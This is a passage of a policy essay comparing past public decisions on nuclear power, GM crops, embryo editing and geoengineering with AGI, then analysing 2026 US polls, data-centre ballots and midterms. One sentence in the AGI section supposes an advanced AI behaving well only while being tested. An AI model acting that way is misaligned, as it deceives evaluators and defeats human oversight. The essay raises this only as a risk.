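The other 3.3% of voters left their ballots blank. Nobody could vote to keep nuclear power permanently, so nearly 97% chose an option that would end it. But 58% chose an option that would first double the number of reactors, so both camps could claim to have won. The Social Democrats didn't want to share a line with the Moderates, so voters also had to choose between two almost identical nuclear policies according to who should own the power stations.

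The referendum was advisory. A few months later, parliament decided to close the last reactor by 2010, a date that had not been on the ballot. By 1985 all twelve reactors were running. In 1997 parliament dropped the deadline, and Sweden did not close its first large commercial reactor until 1999. In June 2010, parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones, and in 2023 it removed the limit on how many the country could have. Six reactors still run, and no government has held another referendum on them.

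Parliament had good reasons to revisit the matter, since a new generation shouldn't be bound forever by its grandparents' choice. But because the options on the ballot were vague about the end of nuclear power, politicians could reverse the policy step by step without clearly overruling the voters. Austrians, by contrast, had been asked about one plant and one law, so the meaning of a no vote was clear.

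### Britain's GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate called *GM Nation?* on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An advisory commission had proposed it, and an independent board ran it on a budget of about £500,000. In six weeks, people held more than 600 meetings and filled in about 37,000 questionnaires. Of the respondents, 86% were unhappy about eating GM food, and more than half wanted GM crops never to be grown in Britain.

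Anyone could come to a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, so people with strong views were more likely to take part. To find out what everyone else thought, the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject on their own and then met again. At first, many of them were unsure. They saw more promise in GM medicines and in crops for poor countries than the self-selected participants did. But as they learned more, they became more worried about the risks.

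The organisers concluded that there was no silent majority in favour of GM crops. The academics who evaluated the debate were more cautious. In their own survey of about 1,360 people, just over a third opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and a large group took neither side. The questions differed, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but the open meetings clearly exaggerated the size of the opposition, although opponents did outnumber supporters. Seventy-seven people are too few to measure national opinion, but they can show how people's reasons change when they get more information.

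The participants were asked for their verdict before the most important evidence arrived. The government had commissioned reviews of the science and the economics to accompany the debate, but they came out when it was nearly over. The results of large field trials followed in October, three months after the last meeting. They showed that GM beet and oilseed rape harmed farmland wildlife more than the conventional varieties did, while GM maize harmed it less.

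The government had promised only to respond. In March 2004, it rejected a blanket ban, opposed the beet and the oilseed rape, and approved one type of GM maize in principle, with conditions. By its own definition, it had taken the public's views into account. Three weeks later, Bayer, which owned the maize, gave it up because the conditions made it uneconomic. Supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food, so farmers would have had trouble selling GM crops anyway. British farmers have not grown a GM crop commercially since, although Parliament loosened the rules for gene-edited plants in England in 2023.

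Here the public got most of what it wanted from a non-binding debate. Shoppers lost nothing by refusing GM food, since it was neither cheaper nor better, and companies had to respect that refusal. This supports the view that markets can carry out a public's wishes, but only where individual customers can protect themselves by refusing to buy.

### Gene-edited babies

Gene editing lets scientists change DNA at a chosen spot. If they edit an embryo, the child will pass the change on to its own children, who can't consent to it. In December 2015, scientists from several countries met in Washington for a summit on human gene editing, chaired by David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter and helped organise Asilomar. The organising committee called it irresponsible to create a baby from an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus"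 that the proposed use was appropriate.

At Asilomar, scientists had asked for time to assess the danger. In 2015, a committee of scientists said that safety was not enough and that society had to agree too. (The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from 2025, sets a similar condition for AI.) But the committee didn't say whose consensus it meant, how to measure it or who would declare that it existed. There was no process for scientists to apply for permission or for the public to refuse it. In 2017, an influential report by the American national academies dropped the requirement that society agree. It would allow clinical trials after more research, under strict conditions and with continuing public participation.

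On the eve of the second summit in November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had helped to create twin girls from edited embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors could already reliably prevent the virus from being passed on, so the girls faced the risks of editing for little medical benefit. The edits also went partly wrong. He had told some foreign scientists about his plans, but none of them alerted the public in time.

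Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui for creating babies from edited embryos. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, after finding that his team had forged ethics documents. China had only weak guidelines against such experiments when he did them, and it made them a specific crime in 2021. By then, about 70 countries prohibited the creation of babies from edited embryos, and no country expressly allowed it.

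The punishment may well have deterred others, but it couldn't undo the edits. The condition of societal consensus had restrained only people willing to respect it. Not everyone has accepted the answer, either. Preventive, an American start-up whose backers include Sam Altman, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. The company says it won't proceed unless research shows that embryo editing can be made safe, but that commitment leaves out the societal consensus that the 2015 condition also required.

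### The SCoPEx balloon

Some scientists think particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, would have sent a balloon to an altitude of about 20 kilometres, released up to two kilograms of material such as chalk dust, and measured how it behaved. The physical risk was tiny, but critics objected to where the research might lead and worried that the hope of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

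Harvard set up an independent advisory committee in 2019. The team planned a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021, to test the balloon's equipment without releasing any particles. In February of that year, the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people whose homeland includes the area, wrote to the committee together with Swedish environmental groups. They complained that nobody had consulted them and called on the committee to cancel the flight. The following month, the committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had talked to people in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew. In March 2024, Harvard announced that the project was over.

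Neither the Saami Council nor the committee had legal power to stop the flight. They succeeded because Harvard cared about its reputation and needed the Space Corporation's launch site. Nobody held a vote, so we don't know whether most Swedes, or most Saami, agreed with the objection. People in hot countries, who might gain the most from a cooler planet, had no say.

In 2022, Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone, and sold "cooling credits" to pay for more. Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Objections ended the careful study, which would have measured its effects, but by then Make Sunsets had already gone ahead with little interest in measurement.

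### Why some of the answers lasted

Asking the public early helped, but how hard it was to stop mattered more. Cambridge decided before Harvard had built its laboratory. Austria decided after its plant was finished, but the plant was not yet in use and could be left idle, whereas Sweden would have had to replace a quarter of its electricity. A public can therefore still refuse a technology after developers have spent a billion euros on it, but refusing becomes much harder once people depend on it.

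The power to refuse also mattered. In Cambridge and Austria, a refusal would have the force of law. *GM Nation?* and SCoPEx show that a public, or a small part of one, can sometimes stop a project without that power, but only because shoppers refused to buy the product or a nervous partner withdrew. The gene-editing summit had no legal power or leverage over the man who ignored it.

A refusal is easier to enforce when it applies to something people can see. Residents of Cambridge knew where the laboratories were and could worry about what went down the drains. A reactor can't start in secret, and neighbours can see a field of maize. He Jiankui, however, could edit embryos in secret with only a clinic and some forged paperwork. A refusal is also easier to enforce when only a few actors have to obey it. Austria had one nuclear plant and Harvard had one balloon, but many laboratories around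 the world could edit an embryo.

Five well-known cases can't prove that these conditions are necessary, because historians write about technologies that provoked a public fight, and far more technologies spread without anyone asking the public. Outside events, such as Chernobyl and Bayer's decision about its maize, also helped bring about these outcomes. A decision may also be undone if nobody keeps track of it, as when Cambridge's council repealed its first ordinance without noticing.

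### How AGI differs

The NIH could control university biologists because it funded them. No government agency has that leverage over a laboratory funded by investors. Private companies still need land, electricity and water, and local officials can refuse a data centre much as Somerville refused the Genetics Institute. Cambridge could set terms for Biogen because the company wanted to be near MIT and Harvard. But a company can train a model wherever it finds enough chips and power, so a town that refuses a data centre may only send the project elsewhere.

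AGI development is also harder to see than a reactor. Anyone can find a large data centre, but from outside, training a new frontier model looks much like any other heavy computing. Internal deployment is even harder to detect. In this respect, AGI is more like He's experiment than Zwentendorf. But because there are so few laboratories, a refusal would be easier to enforce, provided inspectors could see inside them.

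Austria could close its own plant without anyone's help, but fallout from Chernobyl still reached the country eight years after the referendum. A country that refused to build AGI would have the same problem if another country went ahead, and the damage, unlike fallout, might not weaken with distance.

Biologists learned from small, contained experiments that recombinant DNA was safer than they had feared, and the authorities relaxed the rules as the evidence came in. AI laboratories can likewise learn from today's models, but what they learn may not apply to AGI, because a more capable system might behave well only while people are testing it. Starting with strict rules and loosening them later, as Cambridge did, would need tests that such a system could not recognize as tests.

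The greatest difference between AI and these earlier technologies may be the order in which gains and harms arrive. In 1976, recombinant DNA had frightened people but had not yet produced a medicine, and in 2003, British shoppers had nothing to gain from GM maize, so it was easy for the public to be cautious. With AI, hundreds of millions of people already get help with work or homework, while the worst harms are still forecasts. People asked to forbid the next model may remember how useful the last one was, but they have never seen the danger others warn about.

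## What does the public say it wants, and can a poll count as consent?

Across many polls on AI, far more Americans want it to slow down than to speed up. In late November 2026, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, quoted two typical figures without naming the polls. He said 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly, and that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows.

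The "four in five" almost certainly comes from a survey Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological lead. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Gallup did the interviews between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its citations. The figure was therefore about 18 months old when Wiblin quoted it, and it predates the attack on Hugging Face.

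The question also asked about "maintaining" rules when the United States had hardly any federal ones, and Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. The 80% could include both people who want companies to protect passwords and people who want a ban on superintelligence. But a newer poll also found broad support for rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

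The 67% doesn't quite match any of the best-known polls. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% for "too quickly" and 2% for "too slowly" in a February survey. YouGov (2026) found 71% and 2% in early May, and later YouGov polls found 65% and 1% three weeks after that and 63% and 2% in late July. Somebody may have turned Pew's "roughly two-thirds" into 67%, or the number may come from a later poll. The exact figure matters little, since all of these polls found a large majority for "too quickly" and almost nobody for "too slowly".

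### Slower, but not stopped

Few polls ask whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. The best-known exception is from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against building it under present conditions. Using the communications firm Bryson Gillette, the institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and 64% didn't want superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who said "never" and 34% who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. The poll therefore only partly supports Garrison Lovely's prediction that the public would refuse AGI, because the 34% were closer to "not yet".

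The Future of Life Institute released the poll together with the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter it had organised. Only 5% of respondents supported what the institute called the status quo of fast, unregulated development. In the press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated this result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted 5 from 100, which would count everyone who was unsure as an opponent.

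In September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters a simpler question. The poll defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it.

Support for a pause depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in summer 2025 two-thirds of respondents favoured a pause until stronger regulations were in place. The question began "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause", which lends the idea some authority. A year later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who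 back a pause when they can only support or oppose one would probably prefer something milder. That is a likelier explanation for the gap than support halving in a year of alarming incidents.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar preference from a September survey of 2,051 adults. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely and most wanted it to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Both can happen only if China also slows down, and the pollsters didn't ask people what they would give up if it didn't.

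### Who should decide

Americans agree much less about who should be in charge. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 28% wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. But in the full results of the Future of Life Institute's poll, companies ranked only fourth among people's choices for who should determine the development of advanced AI. In Gallup's poll, which seems to have let people choose more than one answer, 54% wanted the government to write the rules, 53% wanted companies to write shared ones, and 16% would let each company write its own. The largest share, 72%, wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release.

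Support for the industry in the Fox poll can't reflect much confidence in its leaders, since Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Demand Progress, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, commissioned a Tavern Research poll of 2,257 likely voters, reported in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans thought companies could be trusted to "adequately prioritize safety".

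Trust in the government is little higher. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lack faith in its ability to regulate AI properly. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026, two-thirds wanted the federal government to do more to regulate AI, but 49% trusted neither party to handle it, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. AP-NORC's September figure was 39%, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Many Americans therefore want the companies restrained but don't much trust the people who could do it.

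The table sets out the main questions. It also includes one from Demand Progress (2025) about proof of safety.

| Subject | What people were asked | Poll | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Pew Research Center, US adults, February 2026 | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Pace | Is AI developing too quickly or too slowly? | AP-NORC, via Labow, 2,140 adults, September 2026 | 64% too quickly, about 25% right, 8% too slowly |
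| Regulation | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly? | Gallup, via Vigers and Lall, US adults, spring 2025 | 80% yes, 9% prefer speed, 11% unsure |
| Regulation | Require independent safety standards even if AI slows? | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Regulation | Must companies prove safety before release? | Demand Progress, 2,000 adults, 2025 | 76% yes, 12% no, 12% unsure |
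| Pause | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks? | Verasight, 1,509 adults, summer 2025 | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Pause | What should companies do? (four options) | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Ban | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | Future of Life Institute, 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | 30% never, 34% only once shown to be safe |
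| Ban | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | Bryson Gillette, via Mousicos, 1,000 voters, September 2026 | 58% oppose |
| Who decides | Who should oversee AI? | Fox News, 1,001 voters, December 2025 | 28% industry, 26% states, 24% Congress, 11% president |
| Who decides | Which party do you trust on AI? | ABC, Post and Ipsos, via The Pulse of NH, 2,545 adults, October 2026 | 26% Democrats, 19% Republicans, 49% neither |

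### What the wording changes

Pollsters can change the answers by leaving out "not sure". YouGov's results for early May add up to 100%, so it apparently didn't let people say they were unsure. Three weeks later, 12% chose none of the three answers about pace, while "too fast" had dropped by six points and "about right" by five. If opinion hadn't moved, the undecided had split almost evenly between those two answers when they had to choose. Offering only two choices has a similar effect. In the poll behind Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, and 23% wanted speed even if it meant mistakes. Gallup, which let people say they were unsure, found about the same majority for caution but only 9% for speed.

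Reminding people of the competition with China moves opinion further. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people which AI policies they preferred, told them about the threat of China leading in AI, and asked again. The share who wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, but half still preferred limits. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, tried a short and a more detailed version of one question. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 72% wanted to slow AI down in both versions, while support for speeding it up rose from 8% to 15%.

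Sponsors can also choose questions whose answers they expect to like. In its more recent report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute says that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered, and the institute had chosen those alternatives. But Fox News, Gallup and the Associated Press, which have no such campaign to promote, also found majorities for caution. Wording changes the size of the opposition and the remedy people prefer much more than it changes which side is larger.

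### Other countries are less worried

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In a survey of 37 countries summarised by Gallup, optimism outweighed concern overall, but people in Western countries were very worried. In 2024, Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China, 83% said yes, along with 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

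In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, and people in Nigeria and Egypt were among the most trusting. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans.

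People in a fast-growing economy may have more to hope for from a new technology and less to lose. Part of the difference may also come from sampling, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are richer, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole. These questions also concerned AI in products and everyday life, so the answers don't show what people think about superintelligence. Still, the American majority for slowing down may not be a world majority.

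### Would a poll pass the tests of consent?

For a public to consent, people must be informed and free to refuse, and their decision must be made before the act, binding and revocable. Polls best meet the requirement that the decision come before the act, because they are quick. AP-NORC interviewed people over five days in September 2026 and published the results ten days later, whereas a citizens' assembly can take nine months. If laboratories paused before a training run, a pollster could easily ask the public about it before the run began.

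Whether respondents are informed is a bigger problem. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in March how much they knew about AI, 34% said "just some" and 19% said "hardly anything". But in a June survey reported by Gallup (2026), 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable. How people rate their own knowledge depends on the answer choices, and neither poll tested what they knew.

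People also answer questions they have never thought about. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude because there is no settled opinion behind it. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion, although no such law existed. AGI doesn't exist yet either, and a pollster has a sentence or two to explain it. A respondent may well base an answer about superintelligence on a film or a bad experience with a customer service bot.

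But non-attitudes can't explain the whole pattern. If most people were guessing, a fair number would guess "too slowly", but only 1% to 8% did in the 2026 polls. People may be expressing a general unease about AI without having any view about training runs, but the unease seems real. It has also grown since the 2023 AIMS survey, in which 2.5% thought AI development was too slow, 30% thought its pace was fine and 19% were uncertain, which leaves about half who thought it was too fast.

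Many people use AI and still worry about it, though critics sometimes cite that use as a reason to doubt the worry. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them at least daily, while more people expect AI to harm society than to help it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. People haven't grown fonder of AI as they have become more familiar with it. Adults under 30 use it the most, but 47% of them now believe that it does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, according to Gallup (2026). In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 57% said it was bad for society, two views that a person can consistently hold.

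A better reason for caution about polls is that people who want slower AI may care more about other issues. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash in the November 2026 elections. A poll respondent can ask for slower AI without giving up anything else, but a voter has only one vote and may base it on prices or healthcare instead. Politicians who know this can ignore a large majority on AI without much fear of losing their seats.

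Polls give people only limited freedom to refuse AGI. Anyone can answer that development is moving "too quickly", but a question about pace presupposes that development will continue. Few pollsters besides the Future of Life Institute have let people answer "never". Lazar and Pascal's complaint about laboratories' consultations also applies to polls, because whoever pays for a poll sets its agenda.

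Polls also don't bind anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that two-thirds of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but no law obliged him or the laboratories to respond. People can change their answers in next month's poll, but polling gives them no power to grant or revoke permission.

These failures don't do much to help a laboratory's case, because consent has to pass every test and failing one shows that it is missing. If most residents of a building tell a survey that they don't want a wall knocked down, the builder can't claim that they agreed, even though the residents' association hasn't voted. Polls are most useful as evidence against the claim that the public tacitly accepts what the companies are doing. A single survey by a campaign group would be weak evidence, but similar majorities in polls by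 Gallup, Demand Progress, Fox News, Pew and Quinnipiac between spring 2025 and autumn 2026 are much stronger.

Those majorities object to the current pace and the lack of rules, but most of the people in them haven't ruled out AGI permanently. Most Americans might support a laboratory that offered to go more slowly and let independent experts test its models. The laboratory would still have to ask them in a way that let them say no, and then accept their answer.

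## What have voters and elections decided so far?

Unlike a poll, a vote can oblige somebody to act. On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new Congress, but there was no ballot question on AGI. People in dozens of towns did vote directly on data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI.

### Local votes on data centres

Ballotpedia, a site that tracks American elections, counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided with limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures against data centres and defeated 13 in favour of them (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). Many news reports instead gave a total of 45 measures, with 33 restrictions passed. Those figures came from an early count by another tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), when 11 results were still incomplete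 or missing (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). In Redbud's later count, voters favoured limits in 44 of the 45 (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). The trackers probably differ over which measures to include.

Of the 41 ballot questions on data centres, five banned all of them and twelve banned most or only the large ones. Nine of the 41 were purely advisory. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes nearly all the measures as bans or halts to planned projects. But it also reports that more than half began as citizens' initiatives, so residents in many towns proposed the measures they voted on.

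Ohio had about half the measures, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the unofficial results:

- In Trenton, 80% voted to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. That limit allows a conventional data centre but excludes the huge campuses that AI companies want. For comparison, a project proposed for Cave City, Kentucky, would use 48 times as much power.
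- In Monroeville, 87% voted against allowing data centres in the village, but the question was only advisory.
- In Grove City, 54.6% voted to require a citywide vote on any development that covers at least 50 acres or uses more than a set amount of power or water.

Grove City's measure is the closest to a standing rule of public consent, and it passed by one of the smallest margins in the state. The margin may have been small partly because the measure also covers large projects unrelated to AI.

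The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where people voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews of large developments. The mayor, who opposed the reviews, disputed that this was simply a vote on data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure wouldn't have affected the data centre a developer was already building there.

Ohio voters told WVXU they were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects quiet. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes therefore warns against treating these votes as support for a ban on superintelligence. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that data centers represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI.

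Both can be true, but the ballots don't record how many people had each reason. Someone who looks forward to AGI may still not want a noisy data center next door, while someone who dreads it may vote for the tax revenue, assuming the company will otherwise build in the next county.

### Projects already under way

Most of the Ohio projects that already had permits or were under construction will probably go ahead despite the votes, WVXU reports. State law often protects "vested rights", which let an owner finish a project under the rules that applied when officials approved it. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* suggests that existing data centres may gain value, because the new limits will keep competitors out.

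Residents of Sprigg Township, Ohio, had been trying since the start of 2026 to pause construction of an Amazon data centre. The township had no zoning rules, so they wrote some, and 53% of voters approved them in November. Residents packed the next meeting and asked the trustees for a one-year moratorium. WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* reports that the trustees took no action and left by the back door while people shouted at them. Amazon's lawyers had written that the company had already invested heavily in the site and was under contract to continue.

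On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). This was the industry's biggest success at the ballot box in 2026, but the vote concerned only the financing. The developer was already building the data centre, and nobody had asked the town whether it wanted one.

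One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In Piqua, Ohio, voters also recalled three city commissioners, each with at least 70% of the vote.

### How much did AI move the congressional elections?

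Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. According to Wiblin, they took at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all major locations for data centres, after campaigning partly against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

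The claim that AI was a "crucial or major factor" for more than half of voters comes from an NBC News exit poll, in which 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor. But a voter can have several major factors and might have chosen the same candidate without this one. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, high costs, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher.

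CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters in its exit poll didn't want a new data centre in their area. Most of these voters still chose Republican candidates, so other things mattered more to them.

In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won 50% to 45.1%. The issue may have helped him, but Democrats also won in states where it was less prominent. Local races are better evidence, because the candidates disagreed about a particular project. In Cave City, a councillor who had voted for a moratorium on data centres ran against the two-term mayor, who opposed the moratorium, and won easily. A political committee had spent heavily on the mayor's side, according to WVXU's *Data centers loomed large in local elections* (2026).

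Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that super PACs in favour of AI, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, also had trouble turning industry money into victories nationally. The best known, Leading the Future, opposed strict state laws on AI and started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules. Both figures are opening sums and don't cover the whole campaign.

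Elon Musk spent $474 million, according to Mother Jones, more than any individual had ever given in one election cycle. But he supported Republicans and conservative groups in general as well as candidates who favoured AI, so it is unclear how much of the spending was about AI. Mother Jones also reports a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. That ratio needs independent confirmation, but if it is even roughly right, the industry and its allies achieved very little with their money.

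### What kind of mandate?

After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development, a new federal department to regulate it, and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Whether voters had authorised any of these proposals depends on what an election can give consent to.

A mandate is an instruction from voters to carry out a particular policy. Voters can give one only if candidates offer different policies, voters know about the difference, and enough of them vote on that basis. The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1990 that presidents who claim a mandate usually can't show that they have one, because their vote totals don't reveal what their voters wanted.

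The problem gets worse with more issues. Suppose five people each vote for the party they agree with on most of three issues:

| Voter | Prices | Healthcare | AI | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party A | Party A | Party B | Party A |
| 2 | Party A | Party B | Party A | Party A |
| 3 | Party B | Party A | Party A | Party A |
| 4 | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party B |
| 5 | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party B |

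Party A wins by three votes to two, but on every issue, including AI, three of the five voters prefer Party B's position. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. A party can win an election without majority support for any of its policies.

That probably didn't happen with AI in 2026, since polls separately found large majorities for slower development. But those majorities include people who want anything from an independent audit to a total ban, and few candidates had asked voters to choose between such policies. So the new Congress has good evidence that people want it to act on AI, but little evidence of which law they would accept.

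Texas voters gave a clearer mandate, but on a narrower question. The Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centre construction and beat Governor Greg Abbott. Abbott had promised to make Texas the "epicenter of AI development", but before the election he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. It still issued some, and Hinojosa said the pause was "in name only". On data centres, voters could compare her promise with his record, which they couldn't do on AGI.

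### From a majority to a law

Any bill on AGI first has to get out of committee. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides whether members hold a hearing or a vote on it, and most bills never get that far. The bill by Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) was still in committee in November. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democratic chairs may be more willing to take it up.

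Ending debate on a Senate bill usually takes 60 votes. With 56 seats, the Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Wiblin thinks they could probably get them for an AI bill, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley have already pushed for action.

The president can then veto the bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to defy Trump, who opposes binding rules. Wiblin expects this to be very hard unless Congress weakens the bill until it achieves little, or another incident shocks people as much as the attack on Hugging Face did.

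He suggests ways around a veto. Congress could attach modest measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could reject nominees for jobs that involve AI. Either chamber could make laboratory staff answer questions under oath, for instance about which models they are training and what evidence they have that recursive self-improvement is safe. None of this would stop a training run, but the answers would help the public make an informed decision.

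These obstacles exist for good reason, since they protect minorities and keep a party with a brief majority from rewriting the law every two years. But they currently favor AGI development, because a laboratory needs no new law to train a more capable model and can continue its work whenever Congress is deadlocked. If the law required permission first, the same deadlock would hold the laboratories back.

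### Closed forums and public hearings

In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer invited technology executives and other guests to nine "AI Insight Forums" with senators. Neither the press nor the public could watch. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call this a consequential mistake. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which rates countries partly on how well they involve the public, and had objected at the time in a letter written with the youth group Encode Justice. They complain that the Senate never published a comprehensive record, and that the report that followed stressed new funding and contained little about safeguards.

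They also argue that several bills, including ones on deceptive AI in elections and on personal data, failed partly because the secrecy kept the public from understanding why they were needed. This is harder to accept, because Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations, and Congress held public hearings on AI that same year. Sam Altman testified at one and Hickok herself at another. The forums' lack of a record is a stronger complaint, because voters couldn't check what the companies had told their senators or hold either side to it.

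Senators have reasonable grounds for closing some meetings. A televised explanation of how a model could help somebody design a pathogen, or how thieves could steal a model's weights, would help people who want to do either. Companies may tell senators more if their rivals aren't listening, and senators may admit ignorance more readily without cameras. Congress's intelligence committees routinely meet in private for similar reasons.

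But this justifies closing a meeting only when its subject is dangerous or confidential, and the forums also covered jobs, copyright and elections. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, before which Rotenberg testified, held public hearings even though it dealt with highly sensitive intelligence. The Senate could similarly hear the technical details of a weakness in private, then publish what it learned about the risk and who had raised objections.

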